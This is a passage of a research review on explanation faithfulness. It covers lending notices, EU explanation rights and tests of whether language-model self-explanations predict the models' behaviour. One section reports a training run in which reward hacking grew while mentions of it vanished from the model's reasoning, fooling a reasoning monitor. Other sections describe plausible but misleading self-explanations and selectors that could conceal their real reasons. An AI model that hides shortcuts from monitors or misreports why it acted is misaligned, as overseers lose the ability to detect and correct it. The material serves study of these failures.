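Shanklin and colleagues use their credit example to question whether the largest Shapley values are the right reasons to disclose. The applicant's shares are 3 for the delinquency, 2.5 for inquiries and 2 each for short history and high utilisation, so a two-reason notice names the delinquency and the inquiries. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose score is no more than 6 above the spotless reference. The applicant's score is 9.5. These are the results of correcting different entries:

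| Corrected entry | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 6.5 | Refused |
| Inquiries | 7 | Refused |
| Short history | 5.5 | Approved |
| High utilisation | 5.5 | Approved |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | Approved |

Correcting either of the unnamed factors would be enough for approval, but the applicant would have to correct both of the named ones. The notice is still useful to someone who can do that. However, if a credit bureau had recorded the applicant's utilisation wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that entry, even though correcting it would reverse the decision.

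Naming all four factors would solve the problem here, and the CFPB would allow it. But with ten or fifty features, the lender has to leave some out.

The lender could instead rank factors by their single-removal values, the fall in the score from correcting each factor alone, and the notice would then name history and utilisation. This rule fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Suppose the 4 points apply if the applicant has a short history, high utilisation or both, and a stricter lender refuses anyone more than 3 points above the reference. An applicant with only these two factors scores 4 and is refused. Correcting either one alone leaves the score at 4, so both have single-removal values of zero and the lender has no reason to give in the notice. Shapley values assign 2 points to each factor, so a notice based on them would correctly name both.

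Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the educational purpose of notices is an argument against ranking by Shapley values but does not supply a replacement. The lender could instead search for the smallest set of corrections that leads to approval. In the original example, correcting either history or utilisation alone would be enough, while in the either-factor case both would need correcting. But this search would leave out the original applicant's delinquency, which added 3 points and is arguably a principal reason. A rule that helps applicants reapply could therefore conflict with the ban on leaving out principal reasons.

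### How close the reference should be to the approval line

Nair and colleagues say that their method works with any approved reference. They leave the choice to the lender but describe several options. Lenders commonly use the best possible value of each feature, or something close to it, though Nair and colleagues think a typical value such as the median would be more reasonable. The most helpful reference for the applicant is the nearest point on the approval line, because it shows the smallest change that would have been enough for approval. The lender could also restrict the search to features that the applicant can change.

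Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference point near the approval cutoff. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the CFPB's two methods compares applicants with people who barely passed. Applicants who want to improve also need to know how they fell short of the standard for approval, not how they differ from an ideal customer. The law does not require this choice, since the CFPB's other method uses the average of all applicants, including those refused.

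The simulated customers show how much the choice of reference can matter. The applicant with a 29.4% risk was only slightly over the 25% limit. In log-odds, that was 0.22 above the approval line but 3.24 above the reference. More than nine-tenths of the difference that the Shapley values divide up is between the reference and the approval line, where the lender would have approved the application anyway.

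The shares for credit age and inquiries are both several times larger than 0.22. Nair and colleagues found noticeable joint effects only between features they later grouped together, so removing the inquiries alone would probably have been enough for approval. This applicant could wait for old inquiries to drop out of the 12-month and 24-month counts, but a short credit history may take many years to become a long one. A notice that gives both reasons, with credit age as the more important, does not show how close the application was to approval or which problem is easier to solve.

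A reference profile near the approval limit can also cause problems. In the small credit model with a limit of 6, two approved profiles each differ from the applicant's in one feature. One has a long history and the other has low utilisation, and both score 5.5. If the lender uses the first as the reference, history gets a Shapley value of 4 and every other feature gets zero. If it uses the second, utilisation gets all 4. Both explanations are exact, but they give different reasons for the refusal.

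*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* describes averaging the shares over several passing applicants to avoid an arbitrary choice. If the lender averages over the two near-line profiles, history and utilisation get 2 each and the inquiries get zero. The delinquency also gets zero, because both profiles include one. A two-reason notice would then name history and utilisation, the opposite of the notice based on the spotless reference. An applicant might reasonably want to know about the delinquency, since correcting it would lower the score by 3 and make a later refusal less likely.

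Nair and colleagues raise two practical objections to comparing a refused applicant with the nearest point on the approval line. The line comes from a model fitted to data, so its exact position is uncertain. The nearest point also differs between applicants, and a lender may find it hard to explain to two customers why it compared them with different profiles. A fixed reference avoids this, but it gives an applicant who narrowly failed the same comparison as one who had no chance.

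### The European right to an explanation

In the EU, the duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 12(1) requires this information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and in plain language. Article 22 gives people the right to contest such decisions, which is hard to do without knowing how the decision was made.

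In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the EU, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman identified as CK a €10-a-month contract. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the credit-scoring company told her it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it gave her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

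An Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again, and a court-appointed expert listed what she should receive, including her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check these, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian judges then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

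The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court says the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

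A formula is the most faithful explanation possible, since anyone able to work through it could predict every score exactly. The Court found it inadequate because the people entitled to an explanation could not be expected to understand it. Anyone can understand "equal weighting", but it didn't account for CK's result. The Court required the company to explain the difference between the assessment it had described to her and the one behind the refusal. The words "actually applied" require faithfulness and Article 12 requires intelligibility, so a company must meet both requirements.

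The Court also suggested that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The credit applicant could be told, for example, "with a longer credit history, your score would have been 5.5 and we would have approved the loan," which an applicant can understand without knowing what a Shapley value is.

This approach makes the lender choose which changes to report. The applicant in the either-factor case would learn nothing useful from a list of single changes, because no single change would reverse the refusal. That applicant needs to know that both factors must change. The Court did not say how many changes, or which combinations, a company has to consider.

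CK could not have tested the company's account against its model because she had no access to the model. Companies may regard the formula as a trade secret. The Court held that a company with this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The authority or court can compare the explanation with the method behind it, which an applicant can rarely do alone.

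### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. If an organisation makes a decision that significantly affects a person, and bases it on the output of a high-risk AI system, it must give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right to contest a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer consulted a model's score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

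Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk under the Act. In July 2026 the EU delayed the rules for these systems by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), by the leasing federation Leaseurope, reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027. The original date was August 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

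The amendment's effect on Article 86 is less certain. Provisions that the amendment did not postpone have applied since August 2, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the obligations for high-risk systems, which suggests it already applies. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that applicants can't rely on it until the high-risk rules take effect. Until a court or regulator settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

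### What applicants learn from a notice

US and EU law both require explanations that people can understand, but neither provides a way to measure understanding. The CFPB describes acceptable methods for choosing reasons, but none for finding out how applicants understand them. The Court of Justice left national judges to decide whether an explanation is intelligible enough, though a judge who has spent months on a case has more background than a typical applicant.

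Nair and colleagues thought that grouped reasons would be easier to explain to applicants, but they used simulated customers and asked no real ones to read a notice. Shanklin and colleagues mention that the research organisation FinRegLab tested commercial notice software, using other criteria to assess the disclosed reasons. Such criteria can show whether software picks reasons that match the model, but not what a refused applicant would conclude from those reasons.

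Counterfactual simulation would suit this problem well. Researchers could show people a refused application and its notice, then ask which of several corrected versions the lender would approve. With the two-reason notice for the small credit model, most readers would probably wrongly choose the version without the delinquency. Asking whether the notice was clear would not reveal this mistake, because "delinquency" and "recent inquiries" are clear terms. The same test could compare that notice with one based on a near-line reference, or with a statement of what would have changed the decision, as the Court of Justice suggested. It would measure whether notices achieve the educational purpose that Shanklin and colleagues identify. The test would need a model whose answers researchers can check, which every lender already has.

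## Language models that explain their own answers

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer on request, whereas a lender's scoring model needs someone to compute one for it. If asked whether a loan application looks risky, a language model can answer yes or no and give reasons that a refused applicant could follow. The reasons may come before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning (called a chain of thought), or after it, as a justification. In both cases the model produces them the same way it produces any other text, so their fluency is not evidence that they led to the answer.

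Formal measures for attributions and rationales are hard to apply to explanations that a language model writes in prose. Infidelity multiplies each feature's weight by the amount that feature is changed, but "I refused the loan mainly because of the missed payment" contains no numerical weights. Comprehensiveness is tested by deleting the input words that a rationale highlights, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out that written explanations need not stick to the words of the input. If the model writes that people who miss one payment often miss another, its explanation doesn't mark any input words for the tester to delete.

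A tester can check a model's explanation of its own answer by deleting the parts of the input that the explanation mentions and seeing whether the answer changes. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that such tests are unreliable for language models. A language model may ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still label a review as positive or negative after a tester has removed every word that expresses an opinion. This could count against an explanation that named those words, since removing them made no difference, but the model may have handled the stripped review differently from the original. Other altered inputs lead the model to refuse to answer. Its answers vary from one run to the next, and a missing comma can change them. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the explained answer may differ from the one the user would otherwise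 have received.

Another common test adds a hint that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. This works only if the hint sways the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hints sway newer models less and less often, so the test has little left to measure. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

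### Simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output for related inputs. Their test is a counterfactual simulation. The observer predicts the model's answer to a second, similar question, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. Simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy:

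simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

An observer who is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.80, the gain is 0.05 and the normalised gain is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, so the explanations removed a fifth of the mistakes. A normalised gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative one means they misled the observer on balance. A rise from 0.95 to 0.96 would also give 0.2, but with 1,000 questions that is ten more correct predictions, which is why Mayne and colleagues warn that the normalised figure is unstable when accuracy is already high without explanations.

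Both figures are net effects, so explanations that corrected 15 of every 100 predictions and made 10 others wrong would score the same as explanations that corrected 5 and made none wrong.

Simulatability gain and infidelity both test whether an explanation predicts the output for a changed input. Infidelity uses a formula to turn the attribution into a prediction, while a self-explanation needs a reader to do that but can contain more than one number per feature. In the small credit model, suppose the lender approves scores up to 6 above the reference. Someone who reads "short history: 2" as the effect of a short history would expect an applicant who scores 9.5 to score 7.5 with a longer history, and still be refused. The sentence "a short history and high utilisation add 4 points, but only together" leads a reader to the correct score of 5.5 and an approval.

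The choice of changed inputs matters as much here as it does for infidelity. If the second question is too different from the first, the reader can't predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. Mayne and colleagues give an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight the model would give the bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

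### Eighteen models

Mayne and colleagues used seven public datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. They turned each record into a short description and a question with two possible answers, such as whether the patient has heart disease. They paired each question with one about another real record that differed in at most two features, so every input described a realistic case, unlike a review with its words removed. They collected 1,000 pairs from each dataset and tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five other language models acted as the readers, and no people took part.

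The explanations raised the readers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. For the best models, they removed about a third of the readers' mistakes. The result held when the readers saw the models' step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. Within the Qwen family, larger models wrote more helpful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

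Some of the remaining mistakes were unavoidable, because no reader can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. To estimate how many, Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal reader who always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the ideal reader would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with a measured 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

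### Other models' explanations

An explanation could help a reader even if it contained nothing specific to the model that wrote it. For example, a paragraph about chest pain and cholesterol might remind the reader what usually matters in heart disease, which the model probably relies on too. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

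| Family of the model to predict | Normalised gain from its own explanations | Normalised gain from other models' explanations | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' explanations of their own answers were better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning a model produces before its answer, which the other model doesn't see, but the Gemma models produce no such reasoning and still had an advantage.

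The table also shows that other models' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the readers learned was not private to the model. The remaining tenth could arise without the model observing its own computation. A model that gives great weight to cholesterol will tend to mention it when writing about heart patients and to rely on it when classifying them, so its explanations would fit its answers better than another model's would. Whether the model observes its own computation doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to predict its answers, but it does matter to a developer who hopes that self-explanations report on hidden processes.

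### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five readers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases across models, with a rate of about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the commercial ones.

One example is a version of the trolley problem. If the car continues straight, four men die, and if it swerves, four women die. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The second question swapped the men and women. A reader who believed the explanation would expect the car to continue again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The four men die in both cases, so a preference for sparing women would fit both answers. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

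The explanation was plausible, since many people hold that principle, and someone who saw only the first question would have had no reason to doubt it. The second question exposed the problem by changing something the explanation had left out.

Mayne and colleagues calculated how much more often explanations were highly misleading when a given feature changed between the two questions. For predictions of income, changes in sex, race and age made no difference, while changes in education and occupation raised the rate. In the breast cancer data, the tumour's degree of malignancy had the most influence on the answers, but a change in radiation therapy raised the rate most. They infer that explanations mislead mostly because models fail to articulate how they use relevant features, rather than because they try to hide social bias. The moral dilemmas are a partial exception, since changes in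 social characteristics slightly raised the rate there. The normalised gain for the dilemmas was also only 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

### The same test with people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a similar test to people and language models. They used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. A model answered a starter question and explained its answer, and then a reader predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question. Hong and Roth call the language models that acted as readers "judges."

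Explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 raised prediction accuracy by about 0.31 for the weaker judge (GPT-3.5) and about 0.15 for the stronger one (GPT-4.1). The stronger judge gained less because it predicted better without explanations. Whether the model wrote its reasons before or after the answer made little difference.

Twenty-eight students then predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions made in seven ways, 100 of each kind. Hong and Roth told the students to guess what "the robot" would answer, regardless of what they themselves thought was true.

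| How the follow-up question differs | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| "All" becomes "some", or a similar change of strength | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| A word gives way to a related one ("car" to "sports car") | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The question includes extra facts | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| An "if" clause reverses an assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 wrote the question | 0.58 | 0.58 |
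| GPT-3.5 wrote the question | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 wrote the question | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| All questions | 0.614 | 0.634 |

Hong and Roth call the overall rise a modest improvement, but it amounts to only about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Assuming the two sets of answers are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.05, so the true effect could be zero. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so the students, like the fraud analysts, became much more confident but not clearly more accurate. On questions with a reversed assumption, they did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation.

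Participants' comments help explain this. They did well when the explanation contained a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. When the follow-up question changed a condition that the explanation did not cover, they had to guess. One participant noted that GPT-4's explanation depended on "all conditions" aligning, and could not tell whether its answer would change if one of them did. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the reader inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a convincing detail can turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

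### Why the judges improved more

The gap between 0.02 for people and 0.15 to 0.31 for the judges is partly due to different rules. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, but the students had to choose yes or no. Much of the judges' gain came from declining less often once they had an explanation.

The weaker judge was tested on follow-up questions that GPT-4 wrote, with and without GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning. Without the reasoning, it guessed on 56.6% of the questions and was right on 84.3% of those, for an overall accuracy of 0.48. With the reasoning, it guessed on 91.4% and was right on 88.2% of those, for an overall accuracy of 0.81. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its accuracy would have been 0.69 without the reasoning and 0.85 with it, a gain of 0.16 instead of 0.33.

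On the questions that people also answered, the judge and the students made the same prediction about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, while random guesses would agree 50% of the time. A judge's gain from an explanation is therefore a poor estimate of a person's gain. Mayne and colleagues measured gains only in language models, which might understand explanations better or worse than people do. Nobody has tested people on the study's 7,000 pairs.

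### What an automated reader can do without the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* examines how language models, acting as readers, come to predict a text classifier's outputs correctly. The classifiers sorted film reviews by sentiment, for example, or biographies by occupation. The reader first studied examples with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicted its outputs for new texts without explanations, much like the participants in the heatmap tests. The classifier got half of the new texts wrong, so a reader that always gave the true label would score 0.5.

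The researchers also gave the reader only the task and the category names, without examples or explanations. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which required matching the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors. A language model and a classifier can make the same mistakes on ambiguous texts, so a reader that sorts the texts by itself can look as if it understood the classifier.

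Explanations changed the scores only slightly for three of the four readers and did not help the fourth in the same way. In one case, bad explanations did as well as good ones. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the idea of a dentist with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the category, but the average score was 0.712 with both. Telling the reader to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score. The researchers say these results are consistent with readers mostly solving the task directly, but they don't claim to have shown that readers ignore explanations.

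An obvious remedy is to hide the category names. If "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", the reader can't answer from general knowledge and must learn from the examples what Class_0 means. But an explanation can then score well simply by revealing the name. The researchers built an explanation that only names the category the classifier chose for each output, so the reader learns that Class_0 goes with "surgeon". It beat all the real methods, even though it contains no information about how the classifier works.

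They recommend that anyone who uses language models as readers should:

- include many texts that the classifier gets wrong, because these separate knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the task;
- compare every method with an explanation that only leaks the label;
- use several readers, report the results for each one, and prefer more capable models;
- repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of effects as well as their statistical significance;
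- choose new or difficult tasks, which the reader can't easily solve from general knowledge.

The reader models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models may make better use of explanations.

Mayne and colleagues' experiment does well by some of these standards. They used five readers and subtracted each reader's accuracy without explanations, which removes the effect of what the reader already knew. The subtraction cannot remove the effect of general knowledge that the explanation adds, but the comparison with other models' explanations shows how large that effect is. The datasets are the weak point. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, object that on familiar tabular datasets a reader can score well by knowing the usual right answer, so a high score may reflect the model's accuracy rather than the faithfulness of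 its explanation.

### Reasoning and attributions on the same test

Simulatability gain requires only a reader, so it can compare self-explanations with attributions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth expressed both in words. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. One kind of explanation named the word or sentence that an attribution method ranked highest. In another, a language model rewrote the attribution in more fluent prose. The table shows the gain in exactly matched answers, in percentage points.

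| Explanation | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| The model's justification after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The model's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A single word barely helped the reader, however high its attribution, but a plain template that quoted a whole sentence helped a great deal. The fluent version did much worse than the template, so judging the explanations by how well they read would have led to the wrong choice. Reasoning written before the answer was far more useful than a justification written after it. The two had done equally well on the general-knowledge questions, so the advantage of one form over another evidently depends on the task.

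The reasoning also helped the reader predict the answers of models that had not written it. Llama's reasoning raised the reader's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage, which agrees with Mayne and colleagues' comparison across model families. For example, a reader who learns from the reasoning that the passage never mentions an office will expect any competent model to decline to say when that office was founded.

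### Training that acts on written reasoning

None of these experiments used models trained to make their explanations look good to the tester. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithful explanations would be if a model had an incentive to misreport. A training run at Google gives some evidence of how such an incentive affects explanations.

During training, a model may find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of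 the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention became about four times as common. A monitor that searched the reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have shown a steep improvement while the problem grew worse. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

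According to passages of Google's report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for detecting misaligned behaviour.

Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to raise their normalised gain. Such training would reward a model for revealing its criteria, but also for anything else that raises the reader's score. The experiment with hidden category names shows that this score can rise without the explanation giving a better account of the model.

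### Judging self-explanations by their use

Because faithfulness is hard to test, *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that researchers should also ask whether self-explanations are actionable, meaning they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. The position paper proposes treating self-explanations as arguments to examine. A doctor might ask a language model for the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, then make the diagnosis themselves. Several models could argue for different views, or a model could rewrite a technical explanation, such as a list of attributions, in language a patient understands.

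For some of these uses, an explanation doesn't have to show how the model reached its answer. The doctor can check the evidence against the patient's record, and whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on the process that produced it. The people who answered law school questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment probably benefited in this way.

The argument weakens when the reader cannot check the reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong, and notes that a lay reader may accept technical language that a doctor would see through. Such a reader might confidently act on an explanation and be worse off. A test of usefulness therefore has to score people's decisions, because their own reports of being helped would not reveal the harm.

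Other uses depend on faithfulness. A developer who reads a model's reasoning to check whether it took a shortcut learns nothing from a good argument for the solution. A self-explanation that cites missed payments may give a refused borrower sensible advice, but if the lender's model relied on something else, following the advice will not change the decision, and in the United States the lender would have broken the rule on accurate reasons. The position paper accepts this point, calling actionability a complement to faithfulness and holding that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But it also advises treating self-explanations as arguments "rather than" faithful accounts, which is consistent with that view only where the reader can verify the argument independently.

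When readers can't check a language model's account of technical explanations themselves, the paper recommends verifying it before it reaches them. Kim and colleagues built a verification step of this kind. They trained three programs to play a survival game with different goals, such as collecting diamonds or avoiding fights, and had a language model explain the programs' moves. These were not self-explanations, since the language model was explaining another system, but the risk of a fluent and false account is the same. A second language model used each explanation to predict what the program would do in an altered situation, and Kim and colleagues ran the program to see whether the predictions came true.

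Explanations from a language model without special tools scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions an evaluator drew from them were correct. Asking the model to reflect on its draft did not help much. Kim and colleagues' method splits the draft into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones on the program itself, and drops or rewrites those that fail. For instance, it may remove the iron from a scene to see whether a move that supposedly depended on iron changes. The method raised the share of correct predictions, but only to 46%, and fluency was almost unchanged at 0.97. Because the predictions came from the explanations, an explanation with simpler claims faced easier tests.

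## Proposals to define faithfulness by what readers take an explanation to say

A refused applicant who reads "short history: 2" may think that a longer history would lower the score by 2, which is false for the small credit model. An actuary may read the same number as half of the joint effect of short history and high utilisation, which is true. To judge whether the explanation is faithful, a tester must first decide which of these it means. Testers usually do this implicitly when they choose which inputs to change. Several researchers have proposed making the decision explicit and basing it on what readers understand.

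### Models that select words and then predict

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers with two parts. A selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Many researchers accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably used nothing else.

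Jacovi and Goldberg show that the selected words can still mislead. Their example is a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the classifier has learned to associate mentions of Iran with negative reviews, and its developers trained the selector to choose the words people would highlight. The selector can then classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which also classifies it as negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the classification, but a reader who sees only "disappointed" has no reason to suspect this.

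The selector could also send a signal through the position of the highlights, for example by marking words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess a model's decisions from the positions alone. For news articles in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. The positions therefore contained information that a predictor could use, but this does not show that any predictor did, because favourable and unfavourable opinions may tend to occur in different places.

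Jacovi and Goldberg draw on the social science that Miller surveyed. When people explain behaviour, they describe a chain of causes and also attribute an intention, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People explain software the same way. Users of a translation system that always renders "doctor" as a man may say that it believes all doctors are men. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require that an explanation accurately describe the causes of a decision and that the model behave as readers suppose when they see the explanation. They call an explanation that meets both demands aligned.

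Readers could take highlighted words in two main ways. They might read them as a summary, meaning the model first selected everything it needed and then made its prediction, or as evidence, meaning the model predicted first and then selected words that support the prediction. Building a model to select words and then predict from them doesn't guarantee that either reading is correct, because a selector trained on the task can make a hidden prediction before it selects.

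Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor reads the whole text and gives an answer, the selector picks out some words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the highlight is evidence in the second sense. They also use this order to answer questions of the form "why this and not that?" In one example, a classifier labelled an article about faulty Siemens phones as technology, when the right label was business. Given the article without its headline, it chose business. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to change the answer to technology.

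This solves less than Jacovi and Goldberg suggest. In the film review, "disappointed" might pass the check, since the predictor may well answer "negative" from that word alone. The selector would no longer control the decision, but it could still leave out "Iran", and a reader who took the highlight as the main reason would be as wrong as before. Jacovi and Goldberg say that the highlight need not include all the evidence. An experiment could test whether readers understand this, but Jacovi and Goldberg worked out their list of likely readings without asking any readers.

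### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues share the view that a test of faithfulness depends on what the explanation is taken to claim. Their contribution is to show where such claims are hidden in the existing scores. They write each score as a combination of three choices:

faithfulness = A [ ℓ(x, x′) ], over inputs x′ drawn from ν

- The comparisons, ν, are the altered inputs x′ that the tester sets against the original input x.
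- The assessment, ℓ, is what the tester counts as a good result for one comparison.
- The aggregation, A, is how the tester combines the results, usually by averaging.

For infidelity, the altered input is x′ = x − I, so the predicted fall w · I becomes w · (x − x′). The assessment is the negative squared error, since higher scores are better in the framework, and the aggregation is the mean.

Comprehensiveness uses only one comparison, between the input x and x′, the same input with the rationale deleted. The assessment is the fall in the output, s(x) − s(x′), and since there is only one comparison, the mean is equal to that fall.

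Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight scores in this way and find three families. Four of the scores are enough to show the pattern:

| Score | Family | Comparison x′ | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Correspondence | x − I, for random I | −( s(x) − s(x′) − w · (x − x′) )² | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correspondence | x with n random features at their reference values | The fall in the output, paired with the sum of those features' attributions | Correlation |
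| Comprehensiveness | Dependence | x without the rationale | s(x) − s(x′) | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Retained support | Only the rationale | s(x′) − s(x) | Mean |

In the correspondence family, the numbers in the explanation should match or track the changes in the output. In the dependence family, disturbing the chosen features should change the output. In the third family, the chosen features should be enough to sustain the output, or disturbing the other features should not change it.

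Faithfulness correlation can depend heavily on n, the number of features the tester chooses to replace at once. For the credit applicant's Shapley values (2, 2, 3 and 2.5), the correlation is −0.75 if n is 1, 0.45 if n is 2 and 0.95 if n is 3. It is negative when n is 1 because history and utilisation, the features with the smallest Shapley values, lower the applicant's score most when removed alone. The result for n = 1 is the relevant one for an applicant who plans to change one thing.

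### One incomplete requirement or rival concepts

Shanklin and colleagues give three reasons why scores might differ. Researchers might hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. They might share a concept that leaves details open, but fill them in differently. Or they might agree on what to measure but make different errors in measuring it.

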